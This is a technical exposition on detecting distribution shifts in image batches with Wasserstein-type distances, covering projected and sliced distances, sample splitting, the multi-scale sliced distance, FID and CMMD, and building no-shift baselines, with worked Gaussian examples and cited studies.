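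A uniform colour offset has this structure. Adding 0.1 to every red value of a 32 by 32 image moves the image 3.2 in one direction, so k = 1 is enough. If the camera adds a different amount of red, green and blue to each image, k = 3 is enough. Photographs don't quite satisfy the independence condition, because an image's average colour is related to the rest of its content. This doesn't matter for a fixed offset, because the full distance and the distance along the offset's direction both equal the offset's length.

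Independent pixel noise doesn't fit the model, because it changes the distribution in every direction. The Gaussian examples show how much of each fault the best subspace can contain:

| Fault | Full W2 | Best 1 dimension | Best 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness raised by 0.05 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Noise of 0.1, half-flat clean images | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Noise of 0.1, variance 1 in all directions | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

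For the half-flat Gaussian, the noise is farther from the training distribution than the brightness fault when measured by the full distance, but much closer when measured by the 50-dimensional distance. Random projection causes the same reversal, and here it happens even with the best possible subspace and unlimited data.

The k-dimensional distance stays close to the full distance when the data depart only slightly from the model. Niles-Weed and Rigollet let Z have different distributions in the two sums, still independent of X₁ and X₂, and prove that the two distances then differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between the two versions of Z. In the half-flat example, if a brightness fault of 0.1 comes with noise of 0.01, this bound is about 0.39. The actual difference is about 0.02, with a full distance of 5.56 and a one-dimensional distance of 5.54.

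### How many images the search needs

Niles-Weed and Rigollet estimate the distance by searching for the best subspace in the samples themselves. Suppose P and Q fit the spiked model and both satisfy the transport inequality that limits the sampling variation of the plug-in estimate, with constant σ. For p between 1 and 2, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\tilde W_{p,k}(P_n,Q_n)-W_p(P,Q)\bigr|\le c_k\,\sigma\left(r_k(n)+\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\right),$$

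where c_k depends only on k, and r_k(n) is the ordinary convergence rate for k dimensions. Apart from constants, r_k(n) is n^(-1/k) when k is above 2p and n^(-1/(2p)) when k is below 2p. The number of pixel values d no longer appears in the exponent.

For W2 and k = 1, r_k(n) is n^(-1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many images. For k = 50, it shrinks as slowly as the error after a random projection to 50 dimensions, so the search helps with estimation only if the shift lies in a subspace of very few dimensions.

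The term with d shrinks faster as n grows but starts much larger. With 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 images and k = 1, it is 4.6 and the other term is 0.18, before multiplying by the unknown constant. The term with d stays larger until n reaches about five billion images. At 50,000 images it is about 0.8, which is small enough to be useful for a brightness fault of 5.54.

No estimator can remove the dependence on d. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that for k = 1, every estimator has an average error of at least a constant times σ√(d/n) for some pair of distributions in the spiked model. They conjecture that estimation would be easier if the subspace were sparse, involving only a few of the coordinates. A brightness offset changes every pixel equally, so it isn't sparse in pixel values, but it would be if each image were first rewritten as a sum of wave patterns, because the average of each colour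 would then be a single coordinate.

### How the search works

For a fixed subspace, the best pairing is the one with the lowest cost. For a fixed pairing, the best subspace is the one that shows the highest cost. A typical solver alternates between the two:

1. Start with any k-dimensional subspace.
2. Project both sets onto it and find the best pairing, or an approximate coupling with the Sinkhorn algorithm. For k = 1, sorting is enough.
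3. For each pair (x, y), form the matrix (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ, and average these matrices to get V. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the paired images lie farthest apart.
4. Turn the subspace a small step towards those directions, then make its rows perpendicular and of length 1 again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the subspace stops changing.

The solver must take small steps because the best pairing changes with the subspace. If it jumped straight to the leading eigenvectors of V, a different pairing might give a much smaller distance there. The solver can also stop at a subspace that no small turn improves, even though a better one exists, and then it underestimates the k-dimensional distance.

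Paty and Cuturi's *subspace robust* distance, also from 2019, avoids this problem by reversing the order. It looks for one coupling whose cost is low in every k-dimensional subspace:

$$S_k^2(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\max_{U}\int\|U(x-y)\|^2\,d\gamma(x,y)$$

The inner maximum is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of V for the coupling γ. This sum is a convex function of γ, so every local minimum is global. S_k lies between the k-dimensional W2 and the full W2. It is also at least √(k/d) times the full W2, because the k largest of d eigenvalues make up at least k/d of their total.

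Niles-Weed and Rigollet give evidence that no fast method can estimate the k-dimensional distance as accurately as an exhaustive search. They consider algorithms that can't use individual images, only averages over the distribution, each with about the error that a sample of a given size would cause. Many standard methods, including gradient descent, can be written in this form. Any such algorithm that estimates the distance accurately for every pair of distributions in the spiked model needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d, even if the averages are as precise as those from exponentially many images. This doesn't prove that no fast algorithm exists, since some algorithms don't have this form.

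The result also concerns the worst case, and a colour offset is an easy case. The offset shifts the mean of the images, so subtracting one sample mean from the other estimates its direction without a search.

### Differences that exist only in the samples

Suppose both sets contain 1,000 images drawn from the same Gaussian, with variance 1 in all 3,072 directions. Each coordinate of the difference between the two sample means has variance 2/1,000. These variances sum to 6.144, so the difference has a typical length of √6.144, or about 2.5. Projected onto the direction of that difference, the two sets form bell curves whose centres are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. A cut halfway between the centres would sort 89% of the images into the correct set, even though there is no shift.

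Searching directly for separation can go further. With 2,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, there is a direction along which all the reference images have exactly the same value and all the batch images share another, about 1.5 away.

Adding images reduces the problem slowly. With 60,000 images in each set, the means are still 0.32 apart. To test how misleading a search can be with a sample of that size, Draxler and colleagues drew 60,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the size and dimension of the full CIFAR-10 dataset. They looked for a direction along which the points resembled a mixture of two narrow bell curves centred at −1 and 1. After 64 steps of gradient descent, the Wasserstein distance to this mixture had fallen to 0.03, compared with 0.1 for a random direction. The histogram had two clear peaks, although the true distribution has only one in every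 direction.

The squared distance between the means of two clean samples of n images each averages 2V/n, where V is the total variance. If clean images have variance 1 in only 26 directions, the distance for samples of 1,000 images is about 0.23.

The search can still be useful if the operator knows what value it gives for clean data. In the 3,072-dimensional example, the max-sliced W2 between two clean samples is between 2.5 and about 3.9. The upper bound comes from pairing the samples at random and taking the direction in which the pairs lie farthest apart. The brightness fault of 0.1 raises the difference between the sample means to about 6.1, well above that range. The same fault raises the full plug-in estimate by only 0.2, from a baseline of more than 75. Comparing the searched value with zero, or with the baseline for a direction fixed in advance, would be a mistake.

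### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

Sample splitting removes the false differences. The operator divides both the reference set and the batch into halves, searches for the subspace using one half of each, and computes the distance between the remaining halves in that subspace. The remaining images did not influence the choice of subspace, so the operator can treat it as fixed in advance when comparing them.

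In the Gaussian example, with 500 images in each half and no shift, the means of the search halves differ by about 3.5. Along the direction of that difference, the W2 between the test halves is only about 0.1. With the brightness fault, the direction found from the search halves is about 32 degrees away from the true one, and the distance between the test halves along it is about 4.7, compared with the true 5.54. Even a brightness fault of 0.015, about four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, moves the mean of the test half by about 0.19 along the chosen direction, which is three times the standard deviation for clean samples.

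Splitting doesn't help if the search picks the wrong direction. A max-sliced search picks the direction with the largest distance, which may not be the one where the distance stands out most from clean variation. In the half-flat example, noise of 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the distance in any one direction. With 500 images in each search half, chance alone moves the means apart by about 2.5 in the directions where clean images vary. The search would pick one of those directions, and the test halves would then show nothing unusual, even though the noise is obvious in any flat direction, where clean images don't vary at all.

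Wang, Gao and Xie (2020), in *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance*, used the k-dimensional W1 to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. They randomly reshuffled the data points between the two samples 100 times and repeated the search each time, instead of splitting the data, so the distances used for comparison also included differences found by chance. With k = 3 and 75 or 100 points per sample, their test detected shifts in Gaussians of 30 to 120 dimensions better than a standard kernel test.

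Wang, Gao and Xie adopted splitting in their next paper, *Two-Sample Test with Kernel Projected Wasserstein Distance* (2021), which compared a linear projection with a curved one built from kernel functions. To create a shifted distribution, they added images of the digit 1 to MNIST until the added images made up 15% of the total. With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, the linear test detected the change in 30% of trials with samples of 200 images and in 78% with samples of 500. The curved projection raised these rates to 66% and 100%. Averaged over all sample sizes, a kernel test without any projection detected the change in 86% of trials, compared with 87% for the curved projection and 51% for the linear one. The shift changed the mix of digits, so these results provide little evidence of how well the tests detect noise or blur.

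In *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, Hu and Lin (2026) use the search half first to find a subspace and then to train a neural network on the projected images. The network approximates the 1-Lipschitz function that best separates the two sets. On the test half, they compare only the network's average output on each set. For large samples, the difference between the two averages follows a normal distribution when there is no shift, so they can set the threshold without reshuffling. They combine results for k = 1, 5 and 10 and for several strengths of a penalty that favours sparse directions.

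They simulated shifts concentrated in the first few coordinates and kept them fixed while adding dimensions. The table gives the share of shifts detected with 250 points per sample and a target false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Shift | Test | d = 60 | d = 200 | d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Hu and Lin | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Mean | Wang and colleagues, linear | 69% | 38% | 14% |
| Variance | Hu and Lin | 100% | 100% | 100% |
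| Variance | Wang and colleagues, linear | 100% | 96% | 50% |

The added dimensions contain no shift, but they add chance differences that the search can pick up. The sparsity penalty suits these simulations because a few coordinates contain nearly all of the shift. It would be much less suitable for a brightness offset if the coordinates were pixel values.

Splitting leaves fewer images for each step. Hu and Lin found that an even split worked best overall. Because the result depends on which images are in each half, they repeated the test with several random splits and combined the p-values. This increased the detection rate, though using more than five splits helped little. When a fault persists, an operator can avoid splitting the batch by searching for the subspace in one batch and testing the next, using separate reference images for each step.

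## One-dimensional projections, image filters and learned features

A search for the best subspace also finds chance differences, which the operator must then rule out with fresh images. Choosing the directions without looking at the images avoids this. If each projection reduces an image to a single number, sorting those numbers gives the best pairing, so there is also no assignment problem to solve.

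### The sliced Wasserstein distance

The *sliced Wasserstein distance* averages one-dimensional distances over all directions:

$$SW_p^p(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\,W_p^p(\theta_\sharp P,\theta_\sharp Q)$$

Here θ is a random vector of length 1, equally likely to point in any direction, and θ_♯P is the distribution of the dot product θ·x for images x from P. Carlier, Figalli and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp comparisons between sliced and standard 1-Wasserstein distances*, credit Marc Bernot with the idea, around 2007. For p = 2, a program estimates the distance as follows:

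1. Draw d standard normal values and divide them by the length of the resulting vector. This gives a random direction θ.
2. Compute θ·x for every image in both sets.
3. Sort the values of each set and average the squared differences between values of equal rank.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for L directions, average the L results and take the square root.

Projecting two sets of n images onto L directions takes 2Lnd multiplications. With 1,000 directions and 1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels per set, that is twice as many as the full cost matrix takes. Slicing saves time on larger sets. With 50,000 images per set and the same number of directions, the projections take 1/25 as many multiplications as the cost matrix, and sorting takes about 1.6 × 10^9 steps, compared with 1.25 × 10^14 for the assignment. The saving shrinks if L grows with n. Tran and Schreuder (2025) note in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample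 Test with Sliced Wasserstein* that using as many directions as images makes the running time roughly quadratic again.

### How many directions and images it needs

Using only L directions adds a random error. *Statistical and Topological Properties of Sliced Probability Divergences* (Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues, 2020) shows that the error in the squared distance is at most the standard deviation of the squared distances across directions, divided by √L. The brightness fault of 0.1 adds a pattern of length 5.54 to every image. The pattern's squared length along a random direction averages 5.54²/3,072, or 0.01, so the sliced W2 is 0.1. The squared distances along single directions have a standard deviation of about 1.4 times their mean, so 1,000 directions give the sliced distance to within about 2%.

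More dimensions can even reduce this error. In *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022) prove a bound that falls as 1/√(Ld) if the difference in means and the largest variance in any direction stay bounded. The bound applies to log-concave distributions, those whose log density is concave, such as Gaussians.

The error from having few images doesn't grow exponentially with dimension either. Each projection is a one-dimensional problem, and Nadjahi and colleagues prove that averaging over directions doesn't make the expected error worse. For SW2 they obtain a rate of n^(-1/4), where n is the number of images, provided the distributions don't have very heavy tails. Nietert and colleagues improve this to n^(-1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, for log-concave distributions. Halving the error therefore takes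 sixteen times as many images at the first rate and about four times as many at the second, compared with 67 million times as many for the full distance in 26 dimensions.

In the Gaussian example with variance 1 in all 3,072 directions, the baseline sliced W2, measured between two clean samples of 1,000 images, is about 0.08. The brightness fault raises it to about 0.13. The baseline is slightly smaller than the fault's true sliced distance of 0.1, whereas the baseline of the full plug-in estimate is about fourteen times the fault's true distance.

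Slicing also corrects the error that makes a faded batch appear closer than a clean one. If every image in this example loses half its contrast, the sliced value rises from 0.08 to 0.5, while the full plug-in value falls. Nadjahi and colleagues found the same effect in ten dimensions when they compared 1,000 points from a Gaussian of variance 4 with samples from Gaussians with a range of variances. Only the sliced distance was smallest at the correct variance.

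### What averaging over random directions loses

For any two images x and y, the squared length of x − y along a random direction averages ‖x − y‖²/d. Projecting the optimal coupling of P and Q onto every direction therefore shows that

$$SW_2(P,Q)\le \frac{W_2(P,Q)}{\sqrt d}.$$

The sliced distance reaches this limit when a fault adds the same pattern to every image, so multiplying it by √d recovers the true W2. For noise, the sliced distance can be far below the limit. In the half-flat Gaussian, where clean images have variance 0 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest, noise of 0.1 has a W2 of 3.9, but its sliced distance times √d is only 0.39. As with a random subspace, the ordinary variation of clean images hides the noise.

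The loss can also prevent detection. In the Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, noise of 0.1 raises the squared sliced estimate for 1,000 images by about 0.00006. This is less than the estimate's variation from one pair of clean samples to the next, which is about 0.0001 with 1,000 directions. The full plug-in estimate can detect this noise with the same number of images.

Carlier and colleagues give a two-dimensional example of the same loss. They compare points spread along a line with the same points scattered perpendicular to it by a small distance ε. W1 is proportional to ε, but the sliced distance is only about ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. This is because the scatter shows up only in projections onto directions nearly perpendicular to the line.

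They also prove how far apart two distributions can be when their sliced distance is small. For distributions in a ball of radius 1,

$$W_1(P,Q)\le c_d\,SW_1(P,Q)^{1/d},$$

where c_d depends only on the dimension. The exponent 1/d is the best possible. For 3,072 dimensions, the last factor falls below one half only when SW1 is below 10^(-924), so the bound gives an operator no useful guarantee. Projecting to k dimensions instead of one improves the exponent only to 1/(d − k + 1). Taking the largest distance over all directions gives 2/(d + 2), which Niles-Weed and Shkrob (2026), in *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances*, prove is also the best possible.

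Stronger guarantees exist when one set is a slightly altered copy of the other. Park and Slepčev (2023), in *Geometry and analytic properties of the sliced Wasserstein space*, show that the sliced W2 is then close to W2/√d. But for 1,000 images in the Gaussian example, their result requires that no image move further than about 0.02, which is less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel value. Niles-Weed and Shkrob assume only that the optimal coupling pairs every altered image with its nearest original, and show that the full distance is then at most C√d·K times the sliced one, where C is a fixed constant and K is at most the number of originals. For noise of 0.1 in the Gaussian example, K is about 70. Neither result helps when the batch and the reference set show different scenes.

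Tran and Schreuder prove that a test based on the sliced distance can detect differences of order n^(-1/2) in that distance, where n is the sample size, and that no test has a better rate. So if two faults have the same Wasserstein distance but slicing shrinks one ten times more than the other, detecting that one takes about a hundred times as many images.

### Replacing random vectors with convolutions

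A random direction gives neighbouring pixels unrelated weights, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. *Revisiting Sliced Wasserstein on Images* (Nguyen and Ho, 2022) therefore replaces each random direction with a sequence of random convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Moving the grid several pixels at a time makes the output smaller, and repeating the operation reduces the image to one number. The program then sorts and averages these numbers as before. Nguyen and Ho report that this *convolution sliced Wasserstein distance* (CSW) compares sets of images better than ordinary slicing.

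Haouchat and colleagues found no such advantage. Of the nine kinds of change they tested with 500 images per set, ordinary slicing with 8,192 directions detected four and CSW detected three. Both missed noise on faces at every strength tested. CSW's weights are random, so its projections still mix directions in which clean images vary a lot with directions in which they vary little.

Another option is to keep the pixels but replace the Euclidean distance between images. Piening and Beinert (2025), in *Slicing Wasserstein over Wasserstein via Functional Optimal Transport*, treat each object, such as an image or a shape, as a distribution of mass, and use the Wasserstein distance between objects as the ground cost for comparing sets of them. An image shifted sideways by one pixel is then only a short distance from the original. Computing this distance for every pair takes a lot of computation,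 so they slice both the distance between objects and the distance between sets.

### The multi-scale sliced distance

Haouchat and colleagues proposed the *multi-scale sliced Wasserstein distance* (MSW), which uses fixed directions suited to photographs. It works on small patches, because a complete set of directions for a whole image would be too large. A colour patch of 5 by 5 pixels has only 75 values, so 75 perpendicular directions describe it completely. MSW uses 72 of them at each scale:

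1. Make smaller copies of every image by repeatedly blurring it slightly and keeping every second pixel in each direction. Images of 32 by 32 pixels give three scales, and images of 256 by 256 give six.
2. At each scale, turn the three colour values of every pixel into brightness, red minus green, and blue against yellow.
3. Slide 24 cosine filters over each of these three channels. Each filter is a 5 by 5 wave pattern with its own horizontal and vertical frequency, and its weights add up to zero.
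4. For each combination of scale, channel and filter, put the responses from all positions in all images of a set into one list.
5. Sort the corresponding lists for the two sets and compute the one-dimensional W2 between them.
6. Square these distances, add them with fixed weights and take the square root.

Written as a formula, the last step is

$$\mathrm{MSW}^2(P,Q)=\sum_q\lambda_q\,W_2^2(P_q,Q_q),\qquad \lambda_q\propto\frac{4^{-s}}{\sigma_q},$$

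where q is one combination of filter, channel and scale, and P_q is the distribution of its pooled responses. The scale number s is 0 for the original size, and σ_q is the standard deviation of the responses in a fixed collection of natural images. The weights add up to 1, and MSW never exceeds W2.

The cosine patterns give nearly uncorrelated responses on small patches of natural images, so each filter adds information the others don't. An operator can also look at each term separately to see whether two sets differ in fine or coarse detail and along which colour axis.

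Pooling greatly increases the number of values. CSW gets one value per image and projection, while MSW gets several hundred from a single filter at full size, even for a 32 by 32 pixel image. Neighbouring positions overlap, so these values are equivalent to a smaller number of independent observations.

### FID and CMMD

Most researchers who evaluate image generators compare features from a trained network instead of pixels. The standard measure is the *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID). It passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 numbers per image. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each set and computes W2 between the two Gaussians, which people usually report squared:

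$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_A-m_B\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2\left(\Sigma_A^{1/2}\Sigma_B\Sigma_A^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here m and Σ are the means and covariance matrices of the features in sets A and B. Two sets with the same means and covariances have an FID of zero, no matter how much their features differ in other ways.

CMMD uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and compares them by their *maximum mean discrepancy*. This measure uses a kernel k(u, v), a similarity score that falls as the feature vectors u and v move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within set A plus the average within set B, minus twice the average between the two sets. CMMD doesn't assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution.

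Neither network is trained to preserve details that don't help with classification or matching text. Both also resize their inputs, which can remove fine patterns before the first layer.

### How faint a change each measure detects

Haouchat and colleagues compared FID, CMMD, CSW and MSW on ten kinds of change. They drew two separate sets of 500 images and altered one set. The table gives the smallest strength at which each measure detected the change in at least 80% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and COCO is a collection of everyday photographs.

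| Change | FID | CMMD | CSW | MSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, CelebA faces | 0.01 | 0.0025 | not detected | 0.0005 |
| Blur, CelebA faces (width in pixels) | 0.33 | 0.22 | not detected | 0.10 |
| Blur, CIFAR-10 (width in pixels) | 0.5 | 0.22 | not detected | 0.15 |
| Grey checkerboard, COCO | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Red–green checkerboard, COCO | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Smooth shading, COCO | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

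The other four changes affected artificial textures, and MSW had the lowest threshold for all of them. It also needed fewer images. For noise of 0.0025 on faces, MSW needed 8 images per set and CMMD needed 128, while FID didn't detect the noise at any set size tested.

Part of this advantage comes from the decision rule. Haouchat and colleagues used an exact statistical test for MSW that gives more weight to the steadier filters, while for the other measures they compared the distance with its values on clean sets. When they applied the test to the features of the other measures, FID's threshold for noise fell to 0.005, CSW detected noise from 0.04, and CMMD's threshold stayed at 0.0025. MSW still had the lowest threshold for nine of the ten changes, so the filters account for much of its advantage.

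Noise of 0.0005 is only an eighth of a grey level, so saving the altered images in ordinary files, which store whole grey levels, would remove most of it. In practice, MSW's advantage matters more for stronger faults when only a few images are available.

The checkerboard tests show how learned features can miss an image fault. Resizing 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet photographs left only 34% to 48% of a red–green pattern's strength. At a strength of 0.02, MSW detected the pattern in every run with 128 images or more. CMMD needed the largest sets to detect it, and FID failed at every set size.

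MSW's results depend on the choice of directions, not only on pooling the responses over positions. When random filters replaced the cosine filters, noise on faces went undetected even at ten times the threshold with cosine filters, and the threshold for blur rose from 0.10 to 0.33. Only the threshold for shading stayed the same. Filters learned from image patches by principal component analysis did as well as the cosine filters on all five changes tested. A patch has so few components that all of them can be kept, including those with little variance, where noise shows most.

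### Comparison with a true distance

Haouchat and colleagues tested whether the measures grow in proportion to W2, using changes for which Brenier's theorem gives the true value. They took two sets of 800 ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and removed or added detail in one set. They divided each measure by its value at one end of the range, so a measure proportional to W2 would follow the true curve. MSW followed it closely for both removed and added detail. CSW also grew in both cases, but reached twice the true value for changes in colour detail. FID and CMMD, which are feature-based, missed added detail.

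This comparison supports using MSW to rank different strengths of the same change. It doesn't show that different faults with equal MSW have equal W2, and constant colour offsets are a clear exception. Each filter's weights add up to zero, so raising every pixel by the same amount leaves all the responses unchanged. The brightness fault of 0.1 therefore has an MSW of zero, although its W2 is 5.54. Haouchat and colleagues confirmed this on faces with a constant red–green offset, which MSW missed at every strength, while CMMD detected it from 0.02 and FID from 0.08. Operators who use MSW can detect such offsets by also comparing the average colours of the images.

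Pooling over positions discards where each response occurred. Suppose a camera is upside down, so every photograph is rotated by 180 degrees. At full size, the pooled responses of 12 of the 24 filters do not change, and those of the other 12 only change sign. MSW can then detect the rotation only if the positive and negative responses of those 12 filters follow different distributions, for example because skies are usually bright and at the top. MSW also compares each filter separately, so it misses changes in how the responses of different filters vary together.

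### Why FID depends on the number of images

Fitting a Gaussian to 2,048 features requires estimating about two million covariances. With 1,000 images, the estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in more than half the directions, and errors in the two image sets' matrices increase the measured distance. Haouchat and colleagues measured this effect by comparing COCO photographs with pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from the photographs' captions. The table gives each measure as a percentage of its value on 30,000 images.

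| Images per set | FID | CMMD | MSW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 494% | 100% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 300% | 98% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 177% | 100% | 100% |

FID's excess falls from 394 to 200 to 77 percentage points, almost exactly in proportion to 1/n. It falls much faster than the error of the plug-in estimate of W2 between high-dimensional distributions, because FID depends only on means and covariances. But an operator still can't compare an FID from a batch of 1,000 images with a published value computed from 30,000. MSW is stable in this experiment partly because Haouchat and colleagues correct its estimate so that it averages zero between clean sets.

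The stability of a distance's value doesn't determine whether it ranks sets of equal size correctly. In another experiment, Haouchat and colleagues tested five designs of networks that enlarge photographs. For each design, they compared a version that produces blurry results with one trained further to produce sharp, realistic ones. Each of 200 draws compared 48 outputs with 48 real photographs of different scenes. At the median over the five designs, the sharper version measured closer to the real photographs in 100% of draws with CMMD, 99% with MSW, 90% with FID and 51.5% with CSW, which is little better than guessing.

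### When features suit the task better than pixels

Network features work better when the shift is in what the images show. Haouchat and colleagues sorted COCO photographs by their largest object and compared all 91 pairs of 14 classes. The median number of images needed to tell two classes apart was 8 for FID and CMMD, 32 for MSW and 64 for CSW. Cars and trucks were the hardest pair to tell apart. CMMD needed 32 images and FID needed 64, while MSW couldn't separate them even with 256, the largest number tested.

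Even so, MSW separated the other 90 pairs without training, because scenes with different objects tend to differ in texture and colour. Each set in this test contained only one class. A rise in a batch's share of trucks from 10% to 20% would be much harder to detect with any of these measures.

An operator worried about a failing sensor or a dirty lens would therefore start with pixel filters, and one expecting new kinds of objects would start with features. Running both takes little time for small images. On one V100 graphics processor, comparing two sets of 1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels took 0.4 seconds with MSW, 8 seconds with FID and 21 seconds with CMMD.

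FID and CMMD also depend on which image differences Inception and CLIP learned to discard, and the deployed classifier may be sensitive to some of those differences. A red–green checkerboard that barely changes the Inception features could still cause errors in a classifier that receives the images at full size.

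## Comparing a batch with a no-shift baseline

Any distance measured for one batch means little without a value from clean images to compare it with. In the Gaussian example with variance 1 in all 3,072 directions, two clean sets of 1,000 images have a plug-in W2 of about 76, which could be mistaken for a large shift. Haouchat and colleagues measured the same effect on textures and small face photographs by repeatedly splitting clean images into two random sets of 8 to 8,192 images. Between these sets, FID averaged 9 to 115 standard deviations above zero, and the convolution sliced distance (CSW) averaged 4 to 9.

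### Building the baseline

An operator can measure the no-shift baseline as follows:

1. Set aside clean images that are in neither the training set nor the reference set.
2. Draw a clean batch of the same size as the batch to be tested, and compute its distance to the reference set with the same solver, projection and settings.
3. Repeat step 2 with other clean images.
4. Compute the distance for the new batch and find its rank among the clean values.

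If there is no shift, the new batch's distance is equally likely to take any rank among the clean batches' distances. With 19 clean batches, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so raising an alarm only in that case gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. This works for any distance measure and any batch size, but the clean batches must not share images, so 19 batches of 1,000 require 19,000 clean images. Operators with fewer images can redraw batches from the same pool, but the false-alarm rate is then approximate.

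The clean batches should also be collected in a similar way to the new one. Five hundred consecutive video frames contain far fewer different scenes than 500 unrelated photographs, so a baseline from unrelated photographs would make ordinary video look shifted.

Reusing reference images in the clean batches makes the baseline too low. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) compared microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. They drew 20 clean batches of 5,000 from 33,560 reference images and measured each batch against the full reference set, so every clean image had an exact copy there. In the Gaussian example, such overlap would leave about 14% of the mass in place and lower the baseline by more than 5. The brightness fault of 0.1 raises the plug-in W2 by only 0.2, so against the lowered baseline even a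 fresh clean batch would seem badly shifted. Guan and Zhou found Wasserstein distances of about 25 times the baseline for images from two new hospitals. The shift was real, since a simple classifier could easily tell the new images from the old, but the overlap may have inflated the ratio.

Standard datasets don't always provide matching clean sets either. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10^-10, which is the probability of a difference at least this large when there is no shift.

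### Batches of different sizes

A baseline for one batch size doesn't apply to another. In the Gaussian example, bounding only the dot products gives a tighter range for the clean plug-in W2 than the earlier calculation did:

| Reference images | Batch images | Clean plug-in W2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 76.6 to 76.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 76.6 to 76.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 76.1 to 76.3 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 75.9 to 76.1 |

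Suppose an operator has a baseline for batches of 1,000 images but collects only 100 on a quiet day. The distance for a clean batch will then be at least 0.3 too high, which is more than the brightness fault would add. If both sets instead grow to 2,000 images, the clean distance falls by about 0.15, which offsets most of the increase the fault would cause.

Enlarging only the reference set barely helps, as the first two rows show. Chewi and colleagues give a general bound on the plug-in estimate's error for W1, which depends on the size of the smaller set. If batches vary in size, an operator can compute a baseline for each size, or draw random subsets of a fixed size from each batch and average their distances.

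### Subtracting the clean value

The baseline can also help to estimate the size of a shift. Papp and Sherlock subtract the squared distance between two clean samples from the squared distance between the batch and the reference set:

$$U=W_2^2(Q_n,P_n)-W_2^2(P'_n,P_n)$$

Here P_n is the reference set, Q_n is the batch and P'_n is a second clean sample, all of size n. When there is no shift, this *centred estimate* averages zero for any n. When there is one, its average relates to the true squared distance in a way that depends on how spread out the batch is:

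- If the two distributions differ only in their means, the average is exactly right.
- If the batch is suitably more spread out than the clean images, the average is at least the true value.
- If the batch is suitably less spread out, the average is at most the true value.

"Suitably more spread out" means the optimal transport map from the batch's distribution to the training distribution never moves two images further apart. If both distributions are Gaussian, this holds exactly when the batch has at least as much variance as the training distribution in every direction.

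Papp and Sherlock also prove that the difference between the *unsquared* distances is, on average, at most the true W2, whatever the spread. This follows from the triangle inequality. If we draw each image in P'_n together with its optimal partner in Q_n, the distance between the two samples is at most the true W2 on average, and replacing one sample with the other changes the distance to the reference set by no more than the distance between them.

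The table applies both estimates to the Gaussian example with 1,000 images per set.

| Fault | True W2 | Average of U | Square root of that average | Difference of unsquared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness raised by 0.1 | 5.54 | 30.7 | 5.54 | 0.2 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.28 | 29 | 5.4 | 0.19 |
| Contrast halved | 27.7 | about −2,100 | none | about −16 |

For the brightness fault, U has a standard deviation of roughly 4 in a single run, so its square root usually falls between 5.2 and 5.9, an accurate estimate from only 1,000 images. For noise, U is a valid upper bound but twenty times too high. For halved contrast, U is negative and therefore useless as an estimate. Papp and Sherlock advise against taking absolute values because that would hide such failures. Here it would give a plausible-looking distance of 46.

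Blur should behave like reduced contrast. A Gaussian blur that wraps around at the image edges weakens or preserves every wave pattern in an image, so it never moves two images further apart, and U gives a lower bound on average. The result for noise on real photographs is less certain. Noise adds variance in every direction, but photographs aren't Gaussian, and clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 removes some of the added spread. Papp and Sherlock expect that operators usually can't verify the condition. In their simulations with Gaussians of 10 and 100 dimensions, U changed from too low to too high at about equal total variances, so comparing total variances gives a rough guide to whether U is too low or too high.

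A batch with both blur and noise may have less variance than clean images in some directions and more in others. In a two-dimensional example of this, with one image per set, the true squared distance is 0.42, but U averages 0.25. Subtracting the distance between two samples of the *shifted* distribution instead gives an average of −0.25, which is also too low.

The centred estimate doesn't remove the dimension problem, and when the distributions differ, it converges no faster than the plug-in estimate. But at any sample size, its bias shrinks to zero as the shift does.

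### What 1,000 images can detect

To detect a fault, an operator only needs to distinguish its value from the clean ones. The brightness fault raises the value by 0.2, and the standard deviation is at most about 0.045. If clean values are roughly normal, 5% of them lie more than 0.07 above their mean. A threshold there would catch more than 99% of batches with the fault, even though an operator couldn't detect it from the raw value of 76 alone.

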